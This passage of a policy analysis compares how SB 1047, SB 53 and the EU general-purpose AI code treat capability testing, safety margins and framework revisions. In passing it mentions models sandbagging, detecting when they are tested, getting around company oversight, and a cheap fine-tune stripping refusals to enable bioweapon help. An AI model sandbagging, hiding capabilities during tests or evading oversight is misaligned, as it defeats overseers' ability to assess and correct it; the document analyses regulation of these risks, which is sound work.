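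| Before training, the developer sets out | Specific tests and sufficient results | Specific tests | A testing procedure |

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, gave the sponsors' reasons for the August changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He explained that models can behave in unexpected ways and nobody can foresee every harm. Reasonable care, meaning the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation, was also the most common standard in existing liability law.

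The bill as passed replaced the June amendments' standard of reasonable assurance, which describes how confident a developer must be in a result, with reasonable care, which describes how it must behave. Suppose a developer uses the best available tests and brings in outside experts, but its estimate of the model's ability still ranges from well below the threshold to well above it. Despite this care, its protocol would have failed under the June amendments, because the tests could not provide the required confidence that the model was safe. Under the bill as passed, the outcome would have depended on what a careful developer does with such an uncertain result, which might be to delay release, limit access or add mitigations.

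### What the bill as passed required

The final text of SB 1047 still required developers to write a safety and security protocol before training a model. The protocol had to identify a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate whether the model, or versions derived from it, posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, and describe in detail how that procedure assessed the risks of post-training modifications. The text no longer mentioned outside experts trying to demonstrate a capability, which left developers freer to decide how hard their testers should try.

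The procedure could take safeguards into account "as appropriate", so under the final bill a developer could argue that a capable model was safe because its mitigations worked. Any allowance for error then had to cover the mitigations as well as the capability test. Under the June exemption, a developer could not rely on refusal training to show that a model was harmless, because removing safeguards counted as a post-training modification.

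Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer had to record the tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the procedure, and keep the records for as long as the model was available plus five years. It also had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place.

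These duties covered a company's own use of a model as well as public release. Foley & Lardner had pointed out in July that the bill did not mention private use, which left it unclear how the bill applied to companies with in-house models. The final wording mostly resolved this.

The final bill replaced the requirement to specify tests before training with a requirement to record them before release. Calvin explained that testing can be iterative, so a developer might not be able to name every test in advance. This is a practical concern, since a test designed before training may prove too easy for the finished model. The final bill would have produced a better record of what developers did, but they would no longer have had to say beforehand what result they would treat as a pass.

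The bill also banned the release of a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it "will cause or materially enable a critical harm". The committee's June version had used "can" instead of "will". Strong safeguards can make a model unlikely to cause harm even if it is capable of it, so the new wording again moved the decision away from capability alone. Unlike most of the surrounding duties, the ban did not mention reasonable care. The text left open whether a developer that tested carefully but reached the wrong answer would have violated the ban.

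### Did reasonable care still imply a margin?

Section 22606(b) of the bill listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

1. the quality of its protocol
2. how faithfully it had followed the protocol
3. whether the protocol was worse than, comparable to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models
4. the quality and rigour of its work to investigate, document, evaluate and manage the risks.

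All four were relevant, but none was conclusive.

The last of these requirements arguably still made a margin necessary, because a rigorous evaluation includes an estimate of its own error. A developer that knows its tests may understate a model's ability, but treats a score of 48 as exact, has not evaluated the risk rigorously. A developer also could not properly assess post-training modifications without estimating how much they might add to the score. The bill further required developers to consider industry best practice and guidance from NIST and similar bodies. If those sources recommended a margin, a developer without one would have needed a good explanation.

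The ban on unreasonable risk also gives developers a reason to keep a safety margin. Suppose the developer with a score of 48 believes there is a 1 in 10 chance that a capable user could push the model past 60. Where the possible harm is mass casualties, a court could well find that chance unreasonable. To reduce it to 1 in 100, the developer has to test better, add mitigations or act at a lower score, which is a safety margin whether or not the law uses the term.

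However, the legislature deleted the words "reasonable margin for safety" from the bill, and a developer's lawyers would have argued that a court should not put them back. The third consideration could also have worked against a margin. If no leading developer kept one, each company could have defended its protocol as comparable to its rivals' protocols. Deciding what care is reasonable also normally involves weighing the burden of a precaution against the harm it prevents, so a developer could have argued that guarding against a small and uncertain error did not justify months of delay.

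The committee's stated reasons for deleting the clause had nothing to do with margins, which weakens the argument that the deletion removed any need for one. The comparison with rivals is a more serious difficulty, but under the bill no consideration was conclusive, and a court could have found a whole industry careless. Reasonable care probably required some allowance for known sources of error, but it did not require a fixed gap or any particular way of calculating one.

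The June text required a developer without the exemption to explain its margin in the protocol before training, whether or not anything went wrong. The final bill would have let the developer say nothing about a margin unless the Attorney General could show that leaving one out was careless.

### A cheap fine-tune by an outsider

The final bill is hardest to apply when an outsider makes a released model dangerous at little cost. Suppose a developer spends $120 million training a covered model and publishes the weights. The model refuses requests about dangerous pathogens. Someone downloads it and spends $50,000 fine-tuning it on laboratory protocols, which also removes the refusals. The modified copy can give practical help with a biological weapon.

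The outsider would have had no duties as a developer, because $50,000 is far below the bill's $10 million floor for fine-tuning. Calvin said this floor protected the open-source community, since smaller fine-tuning projects would never create obligations under the bill.

The original developer's duties extended to the modified copy if it was a "covered model derivative". The bill's definition included unmodified copies, copies with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. A fine-tuned copy counted if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The $50,000 copy fell below the $10 million minimum, and because it was fine-tuned, it did not fit either of the first two categories. Read literally, the bill did not count it as a derivative unless someone combined it with other software.

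Oddly, under SB 1047, a user who switched off an output filter without any fine-tuning would have created a derivative at no cost, but one who spent $50,000 training a model not to refuse requests would not have. The category of fine-tuned derivatives was also narrow. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, so only fine-tuning that cost between $10 million and $30 million would have qualified. If the price of 10^26 operations had fallen to $33 million, the upper limit would have fallen to about $10 million, and no fine-tuning would have qualified until the state changed the computing threshold.

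The legislature probably did not intend this. The committee's June version defined a derivative with an upper limit on computing but no minimum cost, so it clearly included a $50,000 fine-tune. The legislature added the $10 million minimum in August. The stated purpose was to free small fine-tuners from the duties of a developer, but the definitions of "developer" and "covered model" already did that, so repeating the minimum in the definition of a derivative gave them no further protection.

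The original developer's duties for its own model would still have required it to consider the $50,000 fine-tune. Its testing procedure had to assess the risks of post-training modifications, including fine-tuning, whatever they cost. The bill also banned releasing a model that would materially enable a critical harm, and publishing the weights could do that. Calvin's overview supports this reading. According to it, the original developer would not have been responsible if a malicious user could have built an equally dangerous model from scratch just as easily, but it could have been liable if its model had materially helped. Someone with $50,000 cannot train a $120 million model, so the original model would have helped substantially unless another available model served just as well.

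A careful developer could have tried the same fine-tune before release for less than 0.05% of its training budget. The case matters because fine-tuning is usually cheap. Fine-tuning this model with under 1% of its original training compute, the typical amount in Davidson and colleagues' survey, would cost less than $1.2 million, far below the bill's floor.

In June, the Assembly committee had doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against all the fine-tuning that the bill then made it responsible for. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI's GPT-4 was trained on about 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI's guidance said that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples. The committee put those examples at roughly 200,000 tokens, about one part in 65 million of the original data. This comparison overstates the danger, because a change in behaviour is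 not necessarily a new dangerous ability. The 5 June text required a developer's tests to incorporate fine-tuning by outside experts, whereas the final bill required the developer to assess the risk but let it choose how.

### The veto

Newsom objected to how the bill chose which models to cover. The Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) says the key question is whether to regulate models by the cost and amount of computing used to develop them or by the actual risks they pose. Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He added that the bill might hold back useful innovation.

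The pathogen case partly supports the first of these objections. The bill imposed no duties on the person who made the specialised model, only on the developer of the large model underneath. If that person had started from a model that cost $20 million, the bill would not have applied to anyone. But this is an argument for covering more models, which is in tension with the concern about innovation, since wider coverage would have put more developers under the same rules. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, also rejected regulating uses instead of development, arguing that nobody could enforce limits on use once an unsafe system existed.

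## Writing and following a safety framework under SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53 a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law lets developers choose their own tests, thresholds and any safety margin, but they have to publish those choices and follow them. A developer doesn't have to mention a margin, but if it promises one of 15 points, it could break the law by releasing a model that is only 12 points below its threshold.

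### What the framework must describe

The main duty is in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish on its website a framework describing how it "approaches" ten matters. Three of these, cybersecurity, incident response and internal governance, have little to do with safety margins, but the other seven are relevant.

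In the hacking example, the developer's model solved 48 of 100 tasks against a threshold of 60. The developer's framework must describe how it defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The act allows several tiers, so the developer could set a first tier at 45 tasks for extra testing and a second at 60 for added safeguards. The gap between them would work as a margin. This section of the act does not require a second tier or set the distance between tiers.

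When setting its thresholds, the developer can leave out the risk from information that is already public in similar form, but only if it is available from a source other than an AI foundation model. This condition avoids a weakness in the June 2024 text of SB 1047, which let the help people could get from exempt models raise the baseline for the next model.

The framework must also describe how the developer applies mitigations based on its threshold assessments, and how it reviews those assessments and the adequacy of the mitigations when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it "extensively internally". The act does not define "extensively", but thousands of employees writing code with a model every day would probably count, and a few engineers trying it out for a weekend probably would not. The act has no ban on release like SB 1047's, so a bad review stops a release only if the developer's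 own framework requires it.

The framework must also describe how the developer "approaches" using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of mitigations. The word "approaches" makes this duty weaker than it looks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said in its analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025 that the bill simply required developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer could write that it does not use outside testers.

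Outside guidance could still lead a developer to include a margin in its framework, because the developer must describe how it approaches incorporating national and international standards and industry-consensus best practices. If a standards body called for a margin, the developer would have to address the standard, though not necessarily adopt it.

None of the ten items mentions a safety margin, how hard testers must try to elicit a capability, or how to treat uncertainty in a result, and the rest of the act does not supply these requirements either. In the California Legislature's full text, the word "elicit" appears only in the definitions of a critical safety incident, which exclude deceptive behaviour by a model during a test designed to bring it out. The act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of certain harms, but does not set an unacceptable level of that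 risk. The opening findings state that collective safety will depend partly on "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but no operative section makes this a duty. SB 53 leaves other law in place, so a developer whose model caused harm might still have to defend the lack of a margin in an ordinary negligence case.

### How a promised margin becomes binding

The July 2025 version of SB 53 required a developer to write, implement and publish its safety document. By September the legislature had added "comply with" to those requirements, along with a civil penalty for a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. A developer that voluntarily includes a safety margin in its framework therefore has a legal duty to follow it.

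The duty depends on how the developer words its framework. If the developer has written "we stop 15 points below the threshold", it must stop at 45, and releasing the model that scored 48 would be a breach. The state could prove the breach with the framework and the test result. If the developer has instead written "we consider uncertainty when we interpret results", it can release the model at 48, 55 or 59, provided that somebody considered the uncertainty. A paragraph in meeting minutes would probably be enough to show this. A promise to keep "an appropriate margin" falls between the two, since a margin of zero would be hard to defend but a margin of 2 points might not be.

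The developer could keep its promise of a 15-point margin and still weaken the test. In AISI's illustration, a smaller token budget alone lowers a model's success rate by 25 points, which is more than the margin. To bind the developer firmly, the framework would also have to fix the threshold, the test, the token budget and the tools, and specify what the developer stops doing at 45. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) says it is still "legally unclear" what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework.

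A developer can redact the public version of its framework where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It could plausibly withhold a numerical threshold on a pathogen test on these grounds. The developer must describe and justify any redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

### Changing the promise

A developer that finds its margin inconvenient can change it at any time by revising its framework. The act requires a review of the framework at least once a year. The developer must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days of a "material modification", but it does not need anyone's approval, and the act sets no standard for the justification.

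Suppose the model scores 48 on 1 March, three points above the level at which the developer promised to stop. That day, the developer cuts its margin from 15 points to 10, which raises the stopping point to 50, so the model passes. The developer has until 31 March to publish the new framework online. It is unclear whether it could release the model on 2 March, before publishing the change. The Attorney General could argue that the developer must comply with the published framework, so the old margin applies until the new text appears. The developer could answer that allowing 30 days for publication makes sense only if a change can take effect before it is published. A cautious company would avoid the dispute by publishing the change before releasing the model.

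Zhu (2026) points out in *Silent Revision* that the act also does not define "material modification". Cutting a margin by a third would surely qualify. Reducing the token budget might not, and if the budget appears only in an internal testing manual, reducing it would not change the framework.

Zhu's study suggests that readers can miss many changes to a framework if they rely on the developer's own account of the revision. It traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers and checked whether each developer's account, such as a changelog or blog post, identified the changes. For the eight revisions that came with an account, the developers did not clearly identify 252 of 392 material changes (64%). The figure falls to 30% if a vague mention of the right topic counts. Of the changes to existing commitments across all twelve revisions, 75% weakened a commitment, removed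 it or moved it to another document. Developers were also more likely to leave out a weakening (70%) than a strengthening (52%).

These percentages depend on judgment. Zhu used language models for much of the coding, no second person checked it independently, and the 64% falls to 49% when whole sections are counted instead of single commitments. The study also applied its own definition of a material change to individual commitments, so its percentages do not measure breaches of SB 53. Still, it shows a weakness in the duty to justify changes, because a developer can explain a revision as reflecting "a better understanding of the threat" without mentioning that the margin has shrunk. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction.

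A reader could find the smaller margin by comparing the two versions, but the act does not require the developer to keep the old one online. Zhu found that Anthropic had removed three earlier versions of its compliance framework from the site that hosted them. The company has, however, published marked-up copies of five revisions to its main safety policy.

### Reports on individual models

Besides the framework, which is a general document, the act requires a transparency report for each model. A frontier developer must publish this report by the day it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A large frontier developer must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. It can put all this in the system card that developers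 already tend to publish with a new model.

In its summary, the developer could report only that the model "remained below our threshold", without giving the score of 48, the number of tasks or the token budget. A margin promised in the framework would make these details harder to leave out, because the developer would also have to summarise what it did to keep the promise.

The developer largely decides when a changed model needs a new report, because its framework describes how it determines that a model has been substantially modified. One company might count any 5-point gain on its tests as a substantial modification, and another might count only a new training run. If a customer connects the released model to a new library of hacking tools and its score rises to 62, the developer has not deployed anything, so no report is due. The yearly review doesn't cover this change either, because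 it applies to the framework and not to models already in use.

The developer's later training counts towards the limit of 10^26 operations, so it can also bring a model under the law for the first time. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning (training through rewards), the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the improved version is a frontier model. The act does not count the computing customers use to run a model, so customers could get the gains AISI measured from larger token budgets without moving the model closer to the limit.

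An outsider who spends $50,000 fine-tuning a published model would probably have no duties under SB 53, because a frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, enough computing to meet the act's limit, and this person has used a tiny fraction of that amount. The original developer's position is less clear. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups asked the legislature to state that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The act as signed has no such clause, but it also lacks SB 1047's requirement that a developer's tests assess the risks of post-training modifications. The developer therefore chooses whether its safety margin allows for a cheap fine-tune.

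The public learns less about models that a company uses only internally. The framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer sends summaries of any such assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders can read a margin promised in the framework for an internal model but not the summary that might show whether the developer kept to that margin.

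### Why the legislature chose disclosure

After the veto, Newsom asked three academics to lead a working group on how California should govern the most advanced models. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025. It took no position on any particular bill, but summed up its approach as "trust but verify". It recommended that developers publish more about their safety practices and pre-release tests. In a 2024 transparency index, major developers had averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about mitigations.

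The working group knew that tests can understate what a model can do. It wrote that evaluators had a limited set of techniques for eliciting capabilities, and that models can often detect when someone is testing them. It recommended disclosing how rigorous pre-release tests were, including how much time and access outside evaluators had. It also warned that transparency is often not enough without some means of verification.

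Senator Wiener's bill at first followed this advice closely. The July 2025 draft required developers to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and to explain how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) set out amendments that went further in its analysis for a hearing on 16 July. They would have required developers to publish their thresholds and their planned response to each, and to tell the Attorney General when a model first reached a threshold.

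The committee added thresholds partly because Google had said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning alert threshold". Google had set this alert below the level it considered critical, to give itself time to respond. The committee therefore had an example of a safety margin in use, but it asked only for thresholds in its amendments.

| | Committee's July 2025 text | Act as signed |
|---|---|---|
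| Detail in the framework | "Specific detail" | How the developer "approaches" each matter |
| Testing | Procedures, and how far outsiders can reproduce the assessments | How the developer assesses its thresholds |
| Report on each model | Results, reasoning and limitations of the assessments | Summaries of the assessments and results |
| Assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
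| Independent audit | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Following the framework | "Implement" | "Implement, comply with" |
| Safety margin | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Two of the deleted provisions would have helped outsiders judge a margin. One would have required a developer to disclose any limitations in the assessments behind its decision to deploy a model, which could include a low token budget or a lack of fine-tuning. The other would have required the auditor to report any part of the safety document that was too unclear to determine whether the developer had complied. The auditor might well have had to report a promise to "consider uncertainty".

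According to the committee's September analysis, the cuts were made to address "opposition concerns". The Chamber of Commerce and its allies welcomed the less detailed framework but still worried about trade secrets and security. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the removal of testing disclosures among the changes that narrowed the bill. The same rewrite added the duty to comply, so developers had to reveal less about their methods but were more clearly obliged to do what they had promised.

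### Does disclosure reward vague promises?

Anthropic, which supported the bill, argued in a letter quoted by the committee that disclosure was better than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It warned that without a law, competition could give companies growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, Wiener also described SB 53 as a move from liability towards transparency. Tests change quickly, and nobody has a settled method for calculating how much capability they miss. If companies publish their different approaches, legislators can compare them before choosing a rule.

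This is a good argument against writing a number into the law, but it does not explain why the legislature left margins out of the list. The law could have let developers choose any margin, including none, and still required them to publish its size and their reasons for it. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 came close to this by requiring developers to explain in a protocol how their tests incorporated a margin.

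Critics of SB 53 doubt that disclosure is enough. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* concludes that the act provides "disclosure of intentions", but that catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so it must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

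Because SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework, a company that promises a 15-point safety margin takes on a legal risk that one promising to "consider uncertainty" avoids. A careful lawyer would therefore recommend the vaguer wording. xAI's June 2026 revision fits this pattern. According to Zhu, the company replaced a numerical limit on a dishonesty test with general risk criteria that incorporate a "margin of security".

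There is little wider evidence that the law has made frameworks vaguer. Among the eight revisions with a published account, Zhu found that 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them in revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, compared with 72% in those completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show an effect in either direction. Google DeepMind also removed a number from one of its thresholds, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, in a revision completed before the law took effect, so companies evidently have other reasons for removing numbers.

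Defenders of SB 53 can reply that even a vague framework is public, so customers, investors and journalists can see when one company promises a number and its rival does not. The rival may then have to explain itself. The working group expected disclosure combined with outside verification to create this kind of pressure and produce a "race to the top" in safety, but the legislature removed the audits that would have supplied the verification. The laws on AI auditors that Newsom signed in September 2026 may eventually make up for some of that loss.

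New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows SB 53 with nearly identical text but sets higher penalties for repeat violations, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

The critics have the better case on safety margins. Public comparison works when companies answer the same question, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to say whether they keep a margin. A framework that omits the subject is still complete under the law, and it contains no enforceable promise about margins.

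## Testing a model and setting a safety margin under the EU code

A company that has signed the EU code must keep a safety margin, whereas a developer under SB 53 can leave the subject out. The signatory must also explain its margin to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) also sets rules for how thoroughly a signatory must test a model before applying the margin.

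### Testing the model

Before placing a model on the EU market, a signatory must identify the model's risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add mitigations and repeat the process. CSET notes that the same process applies before a significant update. During development, the signatory also runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, such as a certain amount of training compute. A worrying result can be a reason to start the full process early.

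The tests in the full process must be accurate, repeatable by other people, and a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test. A signatory can show accuracy with a large enough sample, repeated runs and checks that the model did not see the answers in training. A test with only 25 hacking tasks would probably not be accurate enough, because its random error is large.

Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation techniques that minimise the risk of under-elicitation and sandbagging. The code lists methods such as fine-tuning and extra test-time compute only as examples, so a signatory can omit one. However, it would need a good reason to skip fine-tuning when users could do it cheaply.

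The testers must at least match what relevant misusers could get out of the model. In the hacking example, the worry is that an unskilled person could use the model to break into networks. Such a person could afford the $10 that AISI's longest runs cost on average, so a test that stopped at 2 million tokens would not meet this minimum. The testers must also match the way people are likely to use the model. If the signatory plans to sell it inside a coding product with web access, they have to test it with web access. They also have to consider tools that people already use with similar models, if the signatory knows of them and cannot rule out the same use of its own model.

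Both conditions are minimums. A signatory whose scenario involves a beginner still can't test only at a beginner's level, because the general duty to use state-of-the-art techniques applies. But the code gives no numbers for the relevant misusers. The closest it comes is a glossary entry on people who might steal a model, which describes a group comparable to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. At about $10 a run, that budget would pay for more than 100,000 of AISI's longest runs. A signatory that used this description for its hacking tests would have to put much more effort into them than one that assumed a lone amateur.

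The test team needs relevant expertise, enough computing power, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It also needs engineers to look for software bugs and refusals that lower the score. The code gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and test methods. A signatory could justify less time for a simple, established test, and a new test of laboratory skills might well need more.

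Independent evaluators must also test the model, with adequate access, information and time. The signatory can skip this step if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing one, or if it can't find anyone qualified after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days. After a failed search, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In practice, this should mean a wider margin, though the code doesn't specify by how much.

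### "Appropriate" and "state of the art"

The standard for elicitation is higher than the standard for the margin. The glossary defines "best practice" as the methods that AI providers accept as the best available at the time, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether the signatory uses best practice, the state of the art or something newer.

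Elicitation must be at least state of the art, so a signatory can't defend a weak test by showing that its rivals run the same one. That comparison might have helped a developer under SB 1047's standard of reasonable care. The safety margin, however, only has to be "appropriate", so a signatory might defend a narrow one by pointing to accepted industry practice. The opening recitals limit this defence by stating that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

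A signatory may struggle to find out what the state of the art is, because some of the best methods are secret. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have required a company to match the best combination of techniques known for its model or comparable ones. It counted only the company's own internal methods and outside methods that were documented and reproducible, so a rival's secret technique was excluded. The final definition has no such limit, although a regulator could hardly blame a company for not using a method it had no way to discover. If the AI Office asks, the signatory must be able to justify the practice it chose.

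### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

The signatory decides by comparing the model with systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels defined at least partly by capability. It must set out and justify these tiers in its Safety and Security Framework. Tiers are compulsory for the four risks that every signatory must examine. For other risks, the signatory can use different criteria if tiers would be unsuitable.

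At least one tier must be above the model's current level. Suppose the signatory sets one tier at 30 hacking tasks and another at 60. If its model scores 48, the condition is met because the model hasn't reached the upper tier. If a later model reaches 60, the signatory has to define a higher tier, so there is always a next tier from which to measure a margin.

For each tier, the Framework describes in broad terms which mitigations the company would need. It also estimates when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes the requirement that companies decide in advance which levels of capability would be unacceptable, instead of using their discretion around the time of release. It also notes that companies now typically compare test results with capability thresholds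 and do not estimate the actual risk. Under the code, a signatory must estimate the probability and severity of harm, though it can use words such as "moderate" or "critical".

The code requires a clearer advance commitment on tiers than on the margin. The Framework must describe how the signatory will use its tiers, but the code only explicitly requires details of the margin in the later report on each model. A company could therefore set a tier at 60, see a model score 48, and then choose a margin of 10. The AI Office could object that a company can't explain how it will use a tier without mentioning the margin. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 left less room for this, because it required the explanation before training.

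The signatory must apply its criteria, with the margin, to each risk and to the overall risk. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. If it does not, or if it foresees that they soon will not be, it must first take steps such as adding mitigations, restricting access, delaying the release or withdrawing a model already on the market, and then repeat the assessment. A model above a tier can still be acceptable if its mitigations are strong enough, so neither the tier nor the margin automatically blocks a release.

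### What the margin has to cover

The margin must be appropriate for the risk and take into account three kinds of uncertainty:

- changes in the sources of risk, such as gains in capability after the assessment
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as under-elicitation or a poor record of accuracy in similar assessments
- failures of mitigations, for example because someone gets around them or switches them off.

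The code's list of sources of risk goes well beyond test scores. It includes the tools a model can use, the number of people using it, how easily someone can remove its safeguards, and the balance between attackers and defenders. Suppose a model's capabilities and its hacking score of 48 stay the same while its number of users grows from one million to fifty million. The chance that one of those users will cause serious harm has probably risen, but a margin measured only in test points would not reflect that increase.

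A signatory can judge the accuracy of similar assessments by retesting its older models. Suppose it has three, and a year after release they scored 4, 9 and 14 points higher than in their original assessments. The average shortfall is 9 points, but a margin of 9 would have been too small for one of the three. The signatory has to decide whether its margin should cover an average shortfall or a large one. A new company has no record of its own and would have to rely on other developers' results.

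The signatory must run a separate set of tests to allow for failed mitigations. These check whether its safeguards work as planned, whether people have got around them, and how likely they are to become less effective. The signatory must test the safeguards under attack, for example with fine-tuning or with prompts designed to defeat refusals. The more the decision to release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the signatory has to test it.

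In the earlier example, the model can solve 70 tasks, but its refusals and filters hold outsiders to 20. The gap between 20 and the tier at 60 gives little protection if one successful attack restores the full 70. The signatory would then need a second safeguard or evidence that such attacks are very hard. The code requires mitigations to be robust enough for the way the signatory releases the model, so a signatory that publishes the weights should probably start from 70.

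### Explaining the margin to the AI Office

The signatory must explain its reasoning in a Model Report and give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market. The report must contain a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, "including details of the safety margins incorporated". It must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

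These two requirements work well together. A signatory that has allowed 5 points for new tools could state that its justification fails if any tool adds more than 5 points. If its tests stopped at 50 million tokens, it could name a larger token budget that would require a new test. The AI Office would then know when the margin was used up. A condition such as "a material change in capability" would comply less clearly, because it gives little idea of what the company should watch for.

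The report must also describe how the testers elicited the model's capabilities, give all the results relevant to understanding the risk, and compare the risk with mitigations in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. For each relevant test, the signatory provides at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples could show that the model kept running out of tokens or refusing tasks. But if a fault affected one task in ten, the chance that none of the five samples would show it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

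If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can submit the full report up to 15 business days late. It must still supply an interim report without delay, including the justification and the details of the margin. A signatory has to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and a published Model Report summary does not have to include the margin.

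#### When the report needs an update

The signatory must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The code's examples include further training after the original assessment, new tools, more computing used to answer, serious incidents, and the occurrence of a condition listed in the report.

SB 53 requires no new report when a customer connects the hacking model to a new library of tools and raises its score to 62. Under the EU code, the signatory must update its report within a reasonable time of learning about the change. The signatory must also monitor models after release, for example by checking software repositories and public forums, so it should have some chance of finding out. If the signatory itself adds the library to its product, it must complete a new assessment and update the report before customers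 get the change.

A better testing method can also trigger an update. After AISI published its results on larger token budgets in March 2026, a signatory that had tested its model at 2 million tokens would have had good reason to think its assessment was materially wrong.

A signatory must provide an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. For a model the signatory runs itself, the allowance for later gains may therefore need to last only about six months.

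The second draft of the code required signatories to reassess models at least every six months. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) removed the fixed interval to avoid unnecessary work. The final text brought back the six-month interval, but only for reports on a signatory's most capable models.

### The margin for "similarly safe or safer" models

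If a new model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model", a signatory can skip the independent evaluation before release and does not have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If this is true for every identified risk, it can also skip the six-monthly updates.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025 or have completed the full assessment. The signatory must know enough about it and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. In a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the drafters gave OpenAI's o3 as an example of the most advanced models of that time. OpenAI could use o3 as a reference even if it never put it through the full assessment.

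The new model must not create a materially different risk scenario or have any known difference from the reference model that would materially increase the risk. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may also disregard a small gain in capability that does not materially increase the risk. The signatory must include "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information when it judges the benchmarks, the other differences and its knowledge of the reference model.

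This margin is hard to reconcile with the code's rule that a new model may score as high as the reference model. Suppose both models take a test of 100 separate tasks and the reference model scores 48. Each score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of about √(5² + 5²), or 7. To be 95% confident that the new model is no more capable, the signatory would need it to score about 12 points lower than the reference model.

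A larger test is one way to reconcile the two rules. With 2,500 tasks for each model, the 12-point allowance shrinks to a little over 2 points. Giving both models the same tasks would usually reduce it further, because some of the random variation cancels out. But more tasks would not fix a difference in elicitation. The signatory should therefore run the comparison at several token budgets, even though the code calls for lightweight benchmarks.

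A series of comparisons could also let capability rise in small steps. A company might treat a model that scores 49 as similar to one that scores 48, then use the model that scored 49 as the reference for one that scores 50. The code does not clearly rule this out, because it leaves open whether a model that used the shortcut can count as having completed the full assessment. Comparing every new model with the original reference would avoid the problem, as SB 1047's stricter comparison rule would have.

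If the reference model loses its safe status, the signatory has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. It does not automatically have to withdraw the new model from the market in the meantime, but the ordinary rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk still applies.

The third draft allowed companies to reuse risk analysis only for models derived directly from a safe one, such as fine-tuned or compressed versions. The drafters warned in their notes that a loose definition of "similar models" could open a "big loop-hole". A separate rule on outside evaluation already allowed comparisons with unrelated models. The final text allows such comparisons for both purposes and adds the safety margin.

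### How the wording changed

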